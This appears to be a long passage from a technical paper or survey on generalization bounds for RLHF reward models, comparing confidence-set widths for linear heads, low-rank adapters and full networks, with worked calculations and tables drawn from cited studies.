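The accuracy theorem of Wasserman and colleagues bounds the Hellinger diameter of the split set, up to constants, by the sum of the error of r₁, √(log(1/δ)/n), and the critical distance ρ from the entropy integral used earlier for chaining. The ρ term remains even if r₁ is perfect. Emmenegger and colleagues write that the worst-case size of their sets "cannot be easily bounded in general", and derive a bound only for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression.

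A prior gives a more detailed account of the cost. Giving each reward a share of δ in proportion to its weight, in the earlier accuracy proof, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every reward in the coded class satisfies

n h(r)² ≤ L(r*) − L(r) + 2K(r) · ln 2 + 2 log(1/δ).

A reward that fits almost as well as r* and has a short description must therefore be close to r* on average over new pairs from the same source. With a million comparisons, the last two terms allow a squared Hellinger error of about 0.011 for a description of 8,000 bits and about 177,000 for one of 128 billion bits. The squared distance can never exceed 2.

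A pessimistic planner's guarantee requires r* to be among the rewards it searches over. If the planner searches only rewards with short descriptions, the guarantee holds only if r* has a short description too, which means assuming realizability in a much smaller class.

If the class can fit any labels, a confidence set with valid coverage can still contain rewards that predict very poorly. Suppose the better response wins with probability 0.75 in every pair and the developer happens to choose r₁ = r*. By the earlier interpolation argument, a reward that memorises 19 percent of the held-out answers and treats the rest as ties still belongs to the set, whatever it predicts for new pairs.

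No better choice of r₁ exists, so the problem comes from the class. If the class allows any scores for unseen responses, the comparisons carry no information about them, and any confidence set with guaranteed coverage must leave those scores almost unrestricted.

### Compression bounds for a single model

PAC-Bayes bounds give useful guarantees for some very large networks because the bounds are narrower in scope. They bound the expected loss of a learned model, or of a distribution over models, by its training loss plus a penalty for its distance from a prior fixed in advance. In the compression version, the penalty depends on the number of bits needed to describe the model. Lotfi and co-workers used this approach in 2023 to prove non-vacuous bounds for language model pretraining.

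Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend the method to models trained on tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by running unit tests. Here "non-vacuous" means that the bound exceeds the accuracy of both random guessing and the original model. For m training prompts, g generated answers per prompt and a model update of K bits, their theorem guarantees with probability 1 − δ that

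true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√g) · √( [K ln 2 + 2 log K + log(2/δ)] / (2m) ).

The proof divides δ among all possible updates according to their description lengths, as in the accuracy inequality above, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each update. The penalty depends only on the final update, so the developer may search for that update with a much larger model.

Zhu and colleagues use this freedom with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. They first train a teacher by reinforcement learning. A student then generates its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student starts from the same pretrained network, but training changes only 3,984 numbers. They then round each of these numbers to one of five levels and compress the result.

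The table gives the sizes of the final updates. We calculated the penalties from the published formula at δ = 0.05, including a small extra term because Zhu and colleagues estimated training accuracy on 4,096 sampled prompts, with 64 answers each.

| Domain | Training tasks | Bits in the update | Penalty, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
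| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These penalties agree with the reported gaps of 6 to 11 points between guaranteed and measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points higher than the original model's. The students keep 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' performance. Without the teacher, the bounds were 15 percent lower on average. Standard LoRA on the same model gave only vacuous bounds, because its updates contain far more parameters.

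The same kind of bound applies to a reward model's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices. With a million comparisons, the penalty would be about 5 percentage points for an update of 8,000 bits and 15 for a 16-bit linear head. For all 8 billion weights it would be about 21,000, which would make the bound vacuous because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Zhu and colleagues did not test reward models, so it is an open question whether one would keep its accuracy under such compression.

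A held-out sample gives a tighter guarantee without compression. With 10,000 fresh comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality limits the estimation error to 1.2 percentage points for a model of any size. Zhu and colleagues use the same principle to test their student models outside the domain they were trained for. The bound does not depend on description length because Zhu and colleagues chose the model before seeing the test data.

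### From a certified model to a set of rewards

A guarantee about one learned reward does not determine which other rewards could be the true one. Suppose held-out comparisons show that r₁ has an expected loss of 0.60 nats. This loss is the randomness in the annotators' choices plus the divergence of r₁ from r*. If the choices are noisy enough, r₁ may equal r*. But if annotators almost always agree and r* has a loss of 0.05, the same loss for r₁ means that the divergence is 0.55 and r₁ misses most of what determines their choices.

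With one answer per pair, separating the two parts means asking whether some other reward in R would predict better, and the capacity term is the price of that search. Two answers per pair would measure the noise directly. The following argument is not from the papers. Let q be the probability that r₁ gives to response a winning, and p the true probability. Ask two independently chosen annotators about the same pair, and let y and y′ equal 1 if they choose a and 0 otherwise. Then

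the expected value of (y − q)(y′ − q) is (p − q)².

The average of this product over held-out pairs therefore estimates the mean squared error of r₁ without reference to the class. With 100,000 pairs, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true error is at most 0.005 above the estimate, with probability 95 percent. The set of rewards whose predictions differ from those of r₁ by at most this upper bound, in mean square over new pairs, then contains r* and excludes rewards that are right only on the sample. The bound may turn out to be large, and guaranteeing in advance that it will be small would again require a capacity argument.

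Even this set limits errors only on the kind of pairs that annotators see, so a policy guarantee would still contain the coverage coefficient C and a factor for the flat parts of the logistic curve. Zhu and colleagues avoid both terms because a program computes the true reward of every answer their model generates, which lets them bound the policy's quality directly. With human comparisons, r* is unknown, and a bound on how well r₁ predicts choices does not bound the quality of the chatbot trained with it.

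## Training only part of the network

Freezing part of a reward model removes the frozen weights from P, the number of trained parameters. The frozen weights still affect every score, but they give the learner no extra functions to choose from. They can be left out of P only if the developer fixes them before looking at the comparisons. Using the comparisons to pick the best of 100 pretrained models adds at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the width. If the developer has already tuned the whole network on the same comparisons, all its weights count as trained.

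### A linear head

The smallest of the usual classes comes from training only a linear head on frozen features, as in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues. For d features, its entropy at scale 1/n is of order d log(BRn), where R and B bound the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. For the running example's head, the bracket bound is about 69,000 nats and the storage count is 65,536 bits, or about 45,000 nats.

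With a million comparisons, the head therefore passes the constant-reward test. By the storage count, the confidence set excludes the constant reward if the average training loss is below about 0.648. The head in *OR Else*, with about one million weights, would take up 16 million bits at this precision, so passing the test would require more than 16 million comparisons.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study the same linear class but ask a different question. They assume that the true rewards are available and ask whether a policy trained on n prompts also does well on new ones. Their first theorem guarantees that training recovers the true weights exactly once

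n > (128F⁴/v²) · [log(1/δ) + d log(432·B′F⁵/v²)].

F bounds the length of the feature vector, B′ is the radius of the region searched, and v is a lower bound on how much the features vary across responses in any direction. The factor d log(…) resembles the entropy of a linear head, but v makes the required number of prompts much larger. The total variance over all d directions is at most F², so v is at most F²/d and the right-hand side is at least 128d³ times a logarithm. For 4,096 features with F = 1 and B′ = 15, we calculate a minimum of about 2 × 10¹⁴ prompts.

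They acknowledge that real features usually occupy a low-dimensional region. Under a weaker coverage assumption, they show that the policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Neither result gives a width for a likelihood confidence set, because the analysis does not involve learning the reward from noisy comparisons.

### From the head's width to a policy guarantee

A confidence set that excludes the constant reward can still give a vacuous policy guarantee. If the coverage coefficient C and the unspecified constant c are both set to 1, Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues bounds the policy's loss by κ√(ζ/n). For the head's 45,000 nats and a million comparisons, √(ζ/n) is about 0.21. At r_max = 5, κ is about 150, so the bound is about 32, although no policy can lose more than 5. At r_max = 1, the bound is 1.08, just above the maximum loss of 1.

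The table shows this calculation alongside two others, all for a million comparisons, C = 1 and δ = 0.05. The third column uses the explicit constants for a finite class and the smaller factor √κ derived earlier. The last column uses an ellipsoid instead of a likelihood set.

| r_max | Theorem 1 with c = 1 | Explicit constants and √κ | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 9.9 |
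| 10 | 4,700 | 120 | 1,400 |

The ellipsoid passes the policy-bound test at r_max = 1. Zhu and colleagues point out that their proof needs no union bound, which saves a logarithmic factor. For linear rewards the loss is convex in the weights, so the error of the best fit depends on the gradient of the loss at the true weights. That gradient is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and its length, suitably scaled, is about √(d/n). Since the gradient is small and the loss has curvature of at least 1/κ, the best fit cannot be far from the true weights.

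With explicit constants, which we worked out for the table, the root-mean-square error in the reward differences on the observed pairs is at most

κ · √( [d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)] / (4n) ).

Two rewards in the ellipsoid can be twice this far apart, which gives the values in the last column. Here C compares the target policy with the observed pairs, not with their distribution. Passing the test takes about 112,000 comparisons at r_max = 1, close to the 90,000 estimated from Wilks's theorem, and 3.9 million at r_max = 5. At r_max = 10, the factor κ makes the ellipsoid worse than the likelihood set.

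All these bounds are worst-case over the class. Chen and Tan show that for linear rewards the loss can fall exponentially in the ratio of n to a hardness parameter, which depends on how far each response falls short of the best one. When the best response is clearly better than the others, small errors in the reward do not change which response the policy chooses.

### Moving many weights with a few numbers

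A developer can also train a few numbers that change weights throughout the network. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights, and let Q be a fixed matrix, for example a random one, with one row for each weight and k columns. The trained model has weights θ₀ + Qz, where z is a vector of k numbers, and training changes only z.

The proof for a linear head carries over. Suppose z has length at most B, and moving z by a distance ρ changes every reward by at most Λρ. Then

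H(ε) ≤ k log(1 + 4ΛB/ε).

The sensitivity Λ replaces the feature bound R. Λ may be very large, because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, but its logarithm is multiplied by k instead of 8 billion. Making Λ a million times larger adds 13.8 nats for each trained number, or about 57,000 nats in total at k = 4,096.

The storage count does not depend on Λ, so 4,096 numbers give the same count whether they form a linear head or change all 8 billion weights. With a million comparisons, the count passes the constant-reward test for k up to about 62,500.

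Zhu, Alur and Kang's compressed student models, with 3,984 trained numbers each, suggest that so few numbers can change a model's behaviour substantially. But those models solved tasks whose answers a program could check, so their success does not establish that a few thousand numbers can capture human preferences.

The subspace must also be chosen independently of the comparisons. Suppose a developer uses the comparisons to decide which 4,096 individual weights to train. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose them from 8 billion is about 63,000, so the choice adds more nats than the 45,000 for the values of the weights. The total of about 109,000 nats still passes the constant-reward test.

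### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and adds a trained product UV to it. If W₀ is d_out × d_in, then U is d_out × r and V is r × d_in. The update has rank at most r and contains r(d_in + d_out) trained weights. At rank 16, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trained weights instead of 16.8 million.

Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, derives a cover for matrices of rank at most r. The proof describes each matrix by r directions for its inputs, r directions for its outputs and r singular values, which say how much the matrix stretches each direction. It then makes a finite list of possibilities for each part. If inputs have length at most B_x and no matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor B_w, the result is

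log N(η) ≤ r(d_in + d_out − r) · log(c·B_x·B_w/η),

with an unspecified constant c. Truong's theorem concerns matrices that have low rank themselves, whereas LoRA adds a low-rank update to a matrix that usually has full rank. But adding the same W₀ to every matrix changes none of the distances between them, so the bound also holds for the update. The cover is uniform over all inputs of bounded length, so we can use it in H(ε).

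The coefficient is r² smaller than the number of trained weights because different pairs of factors can have the same product. If G is any invertible r × r matrix, then UG and G⁻¹V give the same update as U and V. At rank 16, the difference is only 256 out of 131,072 weights.

Truong also covers matrices whose outputs lie in a fixed r-dimensional subspace. This is equivalent to freezing U and training only V, which reduces the coefficient to r·d_in. For a square matrix, also learning the output directions therefore nearly doubles the entropy. A later corollary uses the smaller coefficient even when the output directions are learned, although the preceding lemma supports only the larger one.

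For the running example, we put rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices of all 32 layers. We assume the value matrix has 1,024 outputs, as in some models where several query heads share one value head. Each query adapter has 131,072 weights and each value adapter has 81,920. The total over 32 layers is about 6.8 million weights, or 1.1 × 10⁸ bits.

The adapters have about 109 bits per comparison, so they fail the constant-reward test by a factor of about 100. Their width of 76 million nats also exceeds the whole-class threshold for every r_max considered here.

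The table orders the classes by size. In the second row, U and V are both frozen at random values and only an r × r matrix between them is trained, so the class is a subspace in the sense described above. The adapter rows exclude the 65,536 bits of the reward head, which a developer would normally also train.

| Trained part | Entropy grows like | Trained weights | Bits per comparison at n = 1 million |
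|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | d log(1/ε) | 4,096 | 0.07 |
| 16 × 16 matrices between frozen factors | r² log(1/ε) per matrix | 16,384 | 0.26 |
| Rank-1 adapters | (d_in + d_out − 1) log(1/ε) per matrix | 426,000 | 6.8 |
| Rank-16 adapters with V frozen | r·d_out log(1/ε) per matrix | 2.6 million | 42 |
| Rank-16 adapters | r(d_in + d_out − r) log(1/ε) per matrix | 6.8 million | 109 |
| Whole network | P log(1/ε) | 8 billion | 128,000 |

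Only the first two classes pass. Reducing the rank to 1 is not enough if the adapters cover all 32 layers. Within the limit of 62,500 weights, a developer could train the head and either rank-1 adapters in four layers or rank-4 adapters in one. If the average training loss is 0.55, the limit falls to about 12,900 weights, fewer than the 13,312 in a single layer's rank-1 adapters. With the 26 million pairs used for Skywork-Reward-V2 and a perfect fit, rank-3 adapters in every layer would pass, but rank-4 adapters would not.

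These limits come from an upper bound on the width, but there is evidence that adapters can overfit. The LoRA reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues appeared to memorise their samples. Stored at 16-bit precision, these models would take about 8,000 bits per PRISM comparison.

### How frozen layers affect the entropy

An adapter's effect on the reward depends on the layers above it, even if those layers are frozen. Truong follows a change in the weights through one attention head, much as Shi and Liao do, and shows that each step multiplies the change by a bounded factor. Softmax therefore affects the quantity inside the logarithm in the covering bound, but not the number of weights multiplying that logarithm.

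That analysis stops after one layer, but in the running example the change may pass through up to 31 more. If each later layer at most doubles the change, an adapter in the first layer needs a grid 2³¹ times finer than one in the last, which adds 21 nats per weight. The average addition across all layers is about 10.7 nats per weight, or 73 million nats over 6.8 million weights. This addition alone is almost as large as the whole width from 16-bit storage.

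Freezing the layers helps control these factors. When all the weights are trainable, the proof has to assume the worst values they could take, but a developer can measure the size of a frozen matrix directly. If the later layers have their own adapters, the bound must still hold for every allowed setting of those adapters.

Limiting the size of the updates also controls the entropy. Let s be the most that any one adapter can change a reward, given its norm bound and the sensitivity of the later layers. The norm-based lemma of Trauger and Tewari bounds the entropy of each matrix by about s² log(d_in·d_out)/η², where η is the matrix's share of the allowed error. If 64 matrices share the error equally, the total bound is 64³ times the bound for a single matrix allowed the whole error.

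If we set the unspecified constant to 1, the rank-16 class passes the constant-reward test when s is below about 0.05. The adapters together can then change any reward by at most about 3.5. At a training loss of 0.55, s must be below 0.005, and the adapters can change any reward by at most about 0.3. The calculation does not depend on the rank, so the same limits hold for updates of any rank to those matrices.

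### Linearising around the learned weights

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the gradient argument for linear heads to general networks in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They aim for a bound that does not restrict the complexity of the reward class. They approximate the reward by a linear function near a particular setting of the weights instead of covering the class.

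The bound requires that some weight vector θ* of length at most B gives the true reward exactly. It also requires that the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights has length at most b₁, that the matrix of second derivatives has size at most b₂, and that each second derivative is at most c₁ and changes at a rate of at most c₂ as the weights move. For comparison i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the reward difference at θ*, and let α be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ. This eigenvalue measures how well the comparisons constrain the weights in the least constrained direction. The bound requires α > 0.

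The curvature of the loss has two parts. The first comes from the slope of the logistic function and is the same as for a linear reward. The second is the annotators' noise multiplied by the second derivatives of the reward. An earlier extension by Zhu and colleagues bounded the second part by a constant, so the error bound did not shrink to zero even with infinite data. Chen and colleagues instead use the fact that the noise has mean zero at θ*, so its contribution averages out as n grows.

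Without regularisation, and in the notation used here, their bound on the root-mean-square error in the linearised reward differences is

[a₁ − √(a₁² − 4a₀a₂)] / (2a₂), where

- a₀ = √( [P + 2√(P log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ)] / n )
- a₁ = 1/κ − (P·c₁/α) · √(8 log(2P²/δ)/n)
- a₂ = [8b₁b₂/κ + P·b₁c₁ + 2P·c₂] / α^(3/2).

For large n the bound is close to κ√(P/n). The proof omits a factor of ½ from the Taylor expansion of the loss, but correcting it changes only the constants. For linear rewards, a₂ is zero, and convexity gives the stated bound without the correction.

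The theorem avoids covering numbers, but its bound still depends on capacity because P appears in all three terms. Chen and colleagues state that the bound is vacuous when α = 0. Each comparison contributes a rank-one matrix, so α is zero unless there are at least P comparisons, which means 8 billion for the whole network.

α is zero for LoRA, however many comparisons there are. Replacing U and V with UG and G⁻¹V, for any invertible matrix G, doesn't change the reward, so each adapter has r² directions along which the reward's derivative is zero for every response. The linearised bound therefore never applies to a standard adapter. Freezing one factor removes this redundancy, though other redundant weights could still make α zero.

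Even when α is positive, the theorem applies only if n is large and B is small. The eigenvalues add up to at most 4b₁², so α is at most 4b₁²/P. The required n therefore grows at least as fast as P⁶ if the bounds on the derivatives stay fixed. With b₁ = c₁ = c₂ = 1 and κ at its smallest possible value of 4, n must be at least 576·P⁶, so a network with 84 weights would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ comparisons. The required n is proportional to the square of the curvature bounds, so it is lower if the reward is closer to linear.

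A second theorem uses the gradients at the learned weights, so a developer can compute α without knowing θ*. But its main term grows at least like P/√n instead of √(P/n). A third theorem bounds the loss of a policy that simply maximises the learned reward. Such a policy may exploit errors in any direction, so its bound multiplies the reward error by at least √P. For the running example's linear head at r_max = 1, the bound is at least 21, which is vacuous by the policy-bound test.

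The experiment used α for a more practical purpose, choosing which comparisons to collect. Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with 84 weights for a simulated running robot, with preferences generated from the simulator's own reward. They started with 100 comparisons. Adding 50 chosen at random raised accuracy from 73 to 77 percent, while adding 50 chosen to increase α raised it to 96 percent. Using α worked well even though the sample was far too small for the theorem with the constants assumed above.

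### Linearising around the pretrained weights

Linearising around the pretrained weights θ₀ gives a class whose width does not depend on P. The argument below is not from the paper. Let g(y) be the gradient of response y's score with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ₀, and define the reward as the inner product of g(y) with θ − θ₀. The developer fixes θ₀ in advance, so g(y) is a frozen feature vector with one entry for each weight.

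If g(y) has length at most R and θ stays within distance B of θ₀, the earlier norm-based width for linear rewards applies, with r_max = 2BR. At r_max = 10 and a million comparisons, the width is about 44,500 nats whether g(y) has 4,096 entries or 8 billion. This class therefore passes the constant-reward test if the average training loss is below about 0.649. It needs as many comparisons to pass the policy-bound test as a linear head with the same norm bounds.

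The guarantee applies to the linearised model, not to a network fine-tuned in the usual way. The two agree only while the scores change almost linearly with the weights. The limit on distance can also be strict, because R is large when the scores are very sensitive to the weights, and B must then be small to keep r_max fixed.

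## What a smaller reward class gives up

Training fewer weights narrows the likelihood confidence set but makes realizability less plausible. The class of linear heads contains the true reward r* only if r* is a weighted sum of the frozen features. Otherwise, the set converges on a different reward as the data grow.

### The closest reward in the class

As before, D(r) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true preferences to those predicted by r. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that, in reward-model training, D(r) is the only part of the expected loss that depends on r. Maximum likelihood therefore estimates the minimizer of D(r) over R. We call this minimizer r° and its divergence D₀. In a fixed class, r̂ approaches r° as n grows, but more comparisons do not reduce D₀.

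D(r) averages over the pairs that annotators saw, so r° also depends on those pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves this for DPO, which projects the true reward onto the class, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

The response ranked first can depend on how often each pair is compared. In a hypothetical example, responses U, V and W have true rewards 0, 2 and 1, but the only frozen feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the head trains a single weight w on it. Annotators compare V with U and W with V. The head predicts a reward difference of w for both pairs, but the true differences are 2 and −1. No value of w ranks V, the best response, alone in first place. If 90 percent of the comparisons are between V and U, w approaches 1.5 and W ranks first. If only 10 percent are, w approaches −0.7 and U ranks first.

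Training more weights would fix that problem, but not every kind of misspecification. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs a population in which a small group strongly prefers response b to response a, while everyone else slightly prefers a. With unlimited data, the maximum-likelihood reward ranks b above a, and a larger network would not change that ranking.

### The extra width

Suppose we want the set to contain some good approximation r₁ from R. Its shortfall from the best fit has two parts:

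L(r̂) − L(r₁) = [L(r̂) − L(r*)] + [L(r*) − L(r₁)].

The coverage proof still bounds the first part by log(|R|/δ) for a finite class, because the expected likelihood ratio of any fixed reward to r* is 1 whether or not r* belongs to R. The second part is a sum of n independent terms with mean D(r₁). When r₁ and r* make similar predictions, each term has a variance of about 2D(r₁). A sufficient width is therefore about

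ζ = log(|R|/δ) + n·D(r₁) + 1.6·√(2n·D(r₁)),

where the last term covers the random fluctuation about 95 percent of the time.

For a linear head with 4,096 weights of 16 bits, the capacity term is about 45,000 nats. If the approximation has a divergence of 0.02 nats per comparison, a million comparisons add 20,000 nats, plus about 330 for the fluctuation. With 26 million comparisons, the divergence adds 520,000 nats, while the capacity term stays the same. The divergence contribution equals the capacity term at about 2.3 million comparisons.

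This calculation is pessimistic for r° itself, because the best fit r̂ comes from the same class and is subject to the same misspecification. The typical log-likelihood gap between r̂ and r₁ therefore grows only like n·[D(r₁) − D₀]. For a linear head in the large-sample range, with mild misspecification, the log-likelihood of r̂ exceeds that of r° by about P/2, or 2,000 nats, for any n. A width of that order keeps r° in the set. But as n grows, a set of that width may exclude another member of R that predicts the annotated pairs slightly worse and the target policy's responses better.

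The error no longer vanishes either. For a correctly specified finite class, *Beyond RLHF* (2025) bounds the mean squared error of the fitted win probabilities by 4 log(|R|/δ)/n. Without realizability, the accuracy proof used earlier gives, apart from fluctuations,

h(r)² ≤ D₀ + [ζ + 2 log(|R|/δ)]/n

for every r in the set. If ζ includes n·D₀, the bound approaches 2D₀. At D₀ = 0.02, this allows a root-mean-square error of 0.2 in the win probability however large the dataset.

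The wider set may also fail the constant-reward test however many comparisons are collected. Its width per comparison is always at least D₀, so it can exclude the constant reward only if r° improves on coin-tossing by more than D₀ nats per comparison. The true reward improves on coin-tossing by D₀ more than r° does, so to pass the test the head must achieve more than half of the attainable reduction in log-loss.

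### What a small divergence can hide

An average divergence of 0.02 nats can come from very different errors. A reward has this divergence if it is off by 0.4 on every pair of equally good responses, or if it is exactly right on 99 percent of pairs and reverses the order on the other 1 percent, where 92 percent of annotators would choose the better response.

The second case is more dangerous for a policy optimised for high scores. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds the policy's loss by the largest error in any reward difference, which can be large even when the average error is small. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a two-point example in which the reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the true acceptance rate.

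### Measured gaps between partial and full training

Published comparisons mostly report accuracy, not log-loss. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) provides one of the few direct comparisons on the same data. With 8,000 training pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection, training only the head gave 62.2 percent accuracy on new pairs from the same source, and training the features as well gave 66.1 percent. Training only the head was more accurate on HHH Alignment, a benchmark from a different source.

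*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) compares two kinds of head on a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter model, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. A linear head on 2,048 features chose the preferred reply in 61.5 percent of pairs, and a small nonlinear network did so in 64.9 percent. About one point of the difference came from compressing the network's input. Even with the features frozen, a linear head therefore loses some of the information in them.

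The last column of the table is our rough conversion of accuracy into nats. We assume that a model with accuracy a gives its favoured response probability a in every pair, so its log-loss is −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a).

| Test data | Smaller class | Larger class | Accuracy, smaller and larger | Log-loss saved by the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | Head only | Head and features | 62.2%, 66.1% | 0.023 |
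| HHH Alignment | Head only | Head and features | 68.8%, 65.1% | −0.026 |
| MT-Bench | Head only | Head and features | 67.6%, 67.7% | 0.001 |
| HH-RLHF | Linear head | Nonlinear head | 61.5%, 64.9% | 0.018 |

A divergence of 0.02 is therefore a plausible size for the gap. But with so few training pairs, these differences also include estimation error, and the larger class may not contain r* either.

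The gap depends on the amount and quality of the labels. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared small models trained on frozen features from Gemma 2B with language models trained as reward models. The training sets had 500 to 10,000 comparisons, labelled by another reward model with error rates from about 5 to 45 percent. The small models did as well or better when labels were scarce or very noisy. They also matched the language models on the harmlessness data throughout, but on the helpfulness data Gemma 2B trained as a reward model gained more from additional and cleaner labels. The small models' neural head has just under 600,000 weights, or nearly 10 million bits at 16-bit precision, so even this head is far too large for the constant-reward test at 10,000 comparisons.

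Other results are mixed. *Less is Enough* (2026) reports that LoRA consistently outperformed training the head alone on the RewardBench benchmark. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025), which uses networks of 150 and 400 million parameters, found that DoRA, a variant of LoRA, clearly beat full-rank training on reasoning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) studied prompt-safety classification rather than preferences, and found that full training ranked prompts slightly better than LoRA on data from the training domain.

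These experiments show that the capacity term is a poor guide to how many weights to train. Rank-16 adapters have a capacity term of about 76 million nats. If they removed a divergence of 0.02, their total width would be smaller than a linear head's only above 3.8 billion comparisons. But in the Unified-Feedback experiment, training the features already helped with 8,000 comparisons.

### Why accuracy is not enough

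Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score. Suppose two reward models each choose correctly in 65 percent of pairs. One always gives its choice a probability of 0.65 and has a log-loss of 0.647. The other always gives its choice 0.9 and has a log-loss of 0.874, which is worse than assigning 0.5 to every pair. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant can turn one model into the other without changing any rankings.

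*From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026) reports that rescaling the confidence of a frozen two-billion-parameter model cut its log-loss in classifying pictures of pets from 1.80 to 1.59 nats and left its accuracy unchanged. LoRA reduced the loss to 0.26 nats.

Accuracy close to the rate of human agreement can also mislead. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports about 60 to 62 percent accuracy for linear probes on HH-RLHF and suggests that they are close to the noise floor, because annotators agree with each other only about 63 percent of the time. But an ideal predictor's accuracy can be higher than the agreement rate. If a share p of annotators prefers the better response, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the predictor matches a single annotator with probability p. With 63 percent agreement, the accuracy ceiling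 could be anywhere from 63 to 75.5 percent, depending on how the noise varies between pairs. Kirin's nonlinear head already reaches 64.9 percent, which is above the agreement rate.

If the annotators come from one population, the same agreement rate implies that the true choice probabilities have a log-loss between 0.51 and 0.56 nats. The constant-confidence estimate of the log-loss for Kirin's linear head is 0.67 nats, so the head's divergence from the true probabilities could exceed 0.1 nats. That would add more than 100,000 nats to the width at a million comparisons. The head would also capture far less than half of the attainable reduction in log-loss.

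Measuring log-loss directly would be easy. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) measured it on 41,507 held-out human comparisons for models that predict which of two chatbots would win. We estimate that a sample of that size could measure a log-loss gap of 0.02 between two reward models to within about 0.002.

### Choosing the class after seeing the data

Using the comparisons to choose among K classes adds log K nats to the width, as it does for K pretrained models. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) compared LoRA ranks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 and found average test accuracies of 67.6, 68.3, 68.7, 67.1 and 63.8 percent, with one random seed each. Choosing the best of the five ranks adds 1.6 nats, unless the developer uses separate comparisons to choose it.

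However, the log K term accounts only for the search. If r* needs rank 16 and the developer picks rank 4, the set still doesn't contain r*. Combining the sets for all five ranks would cover r* whenever one of them does, but the combined set would include the rank-64 set and so be at least as wide.

Choosing individual features takes extra nats, though it can still save many overall. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove that if only k of d features matter, the best possible squared error in the reward differences is of order k log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. In their experiments with a frozen Llama model, a penalty on the head's weights raised accuracy by at least 3 percent. On one dataset, with 3,200 comparisons, the fitted head used about 7.5 percent of its 2,048 features, or about 154. By our count, specifying which 154 features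 to use takes about 540 nats and storing their 16-bit weights takes another 1,700, compared with 22,700 for storing all 2,048 weights.

### When pretrained features count as fixed

Features count as fixed if the annotators' answers did not influence them. If the comparisons are independent, the features may also depend on the prompts and responses. Features pretrained on general text therefore count as fixed, unless that text includes a published copy of the preference dataset with its labels.

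*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) freezes reward models trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, then fits linear probes to human HelpSteer3 labels. This is a reasonable way to measure what the features retain, as long as the test labels are new. But for a likelihood confidence set, counting only the probe's weights would be wrong if the same human labels had also influenced the features.

If m of the n answers influenced the frozen network, they could have produced at most 2ᵐ different networks, so a union bound accounts for the overlap by adding m log 2 nats to the width. This is at most about 6,900 nats for an overlap of 10,000 comparisons and 693,000 for an overlap of a million, which is the trivial width. Leaving the shared comparisons out of the likelihood avoids this increase. A developer can also start from the plain pretrained model, which may lose little accuracy. In *Low-Resource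 Preference Adaptation*, linear probes on pretrained and preference-tuned models mostly differed by less than 3 percent.

Separately, overlap between training and test pairs can make a small class look much better than it is. The first version of Kirin's paper reported 84.5 percent for a linear probe tested on examples from its own training pairs. The corrected figure, shown in the table, is 61.5 percent.

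### Which reward the theorem describes

The case for restricting the reward class is that a theorem with a usable width is better than one whose confidence set is wide enough to include every reward, and the measured loss in accuracy is often only a few points. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward is exactly linear in fixed features. Yao and colleagues make the same assumption, keeping the features fixed for simplicity.

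People's preferences may not be linear in features chosen for predicting text. If they are not, the guarantee for a pessimistic policy applies only to r°, and the policy may even do worse than the reference policy under people's actual reward.

A similar difficulty arises in analyses that drop the linear assumption. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) give a bound that applies to any learned reward and multiplies its root-mean-square error by a coverage coefficient. They note that this error typically cannot be determined from preference labels.

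The labels can, however, show that a small class is wrong. A test based on the earlier split likelihood set trains a full network on half the comparisons and compares its log-likelihood on the other half with that of the linear head that fits that other half best. If r* were linear in the features, the network's log-likelihood would be higher by 3 nats or more at most 5 percent of the time. If instead the network's expected loss were 0.02 nats per comparison lower than that of r°, it would gain 10,000 nats over r° on 500,000 held-out comparisons. The linear head would recover about 2,000 of these by fitting the held-out labels, and the remaining 8,000 would clearly reject realizability for the linear class.
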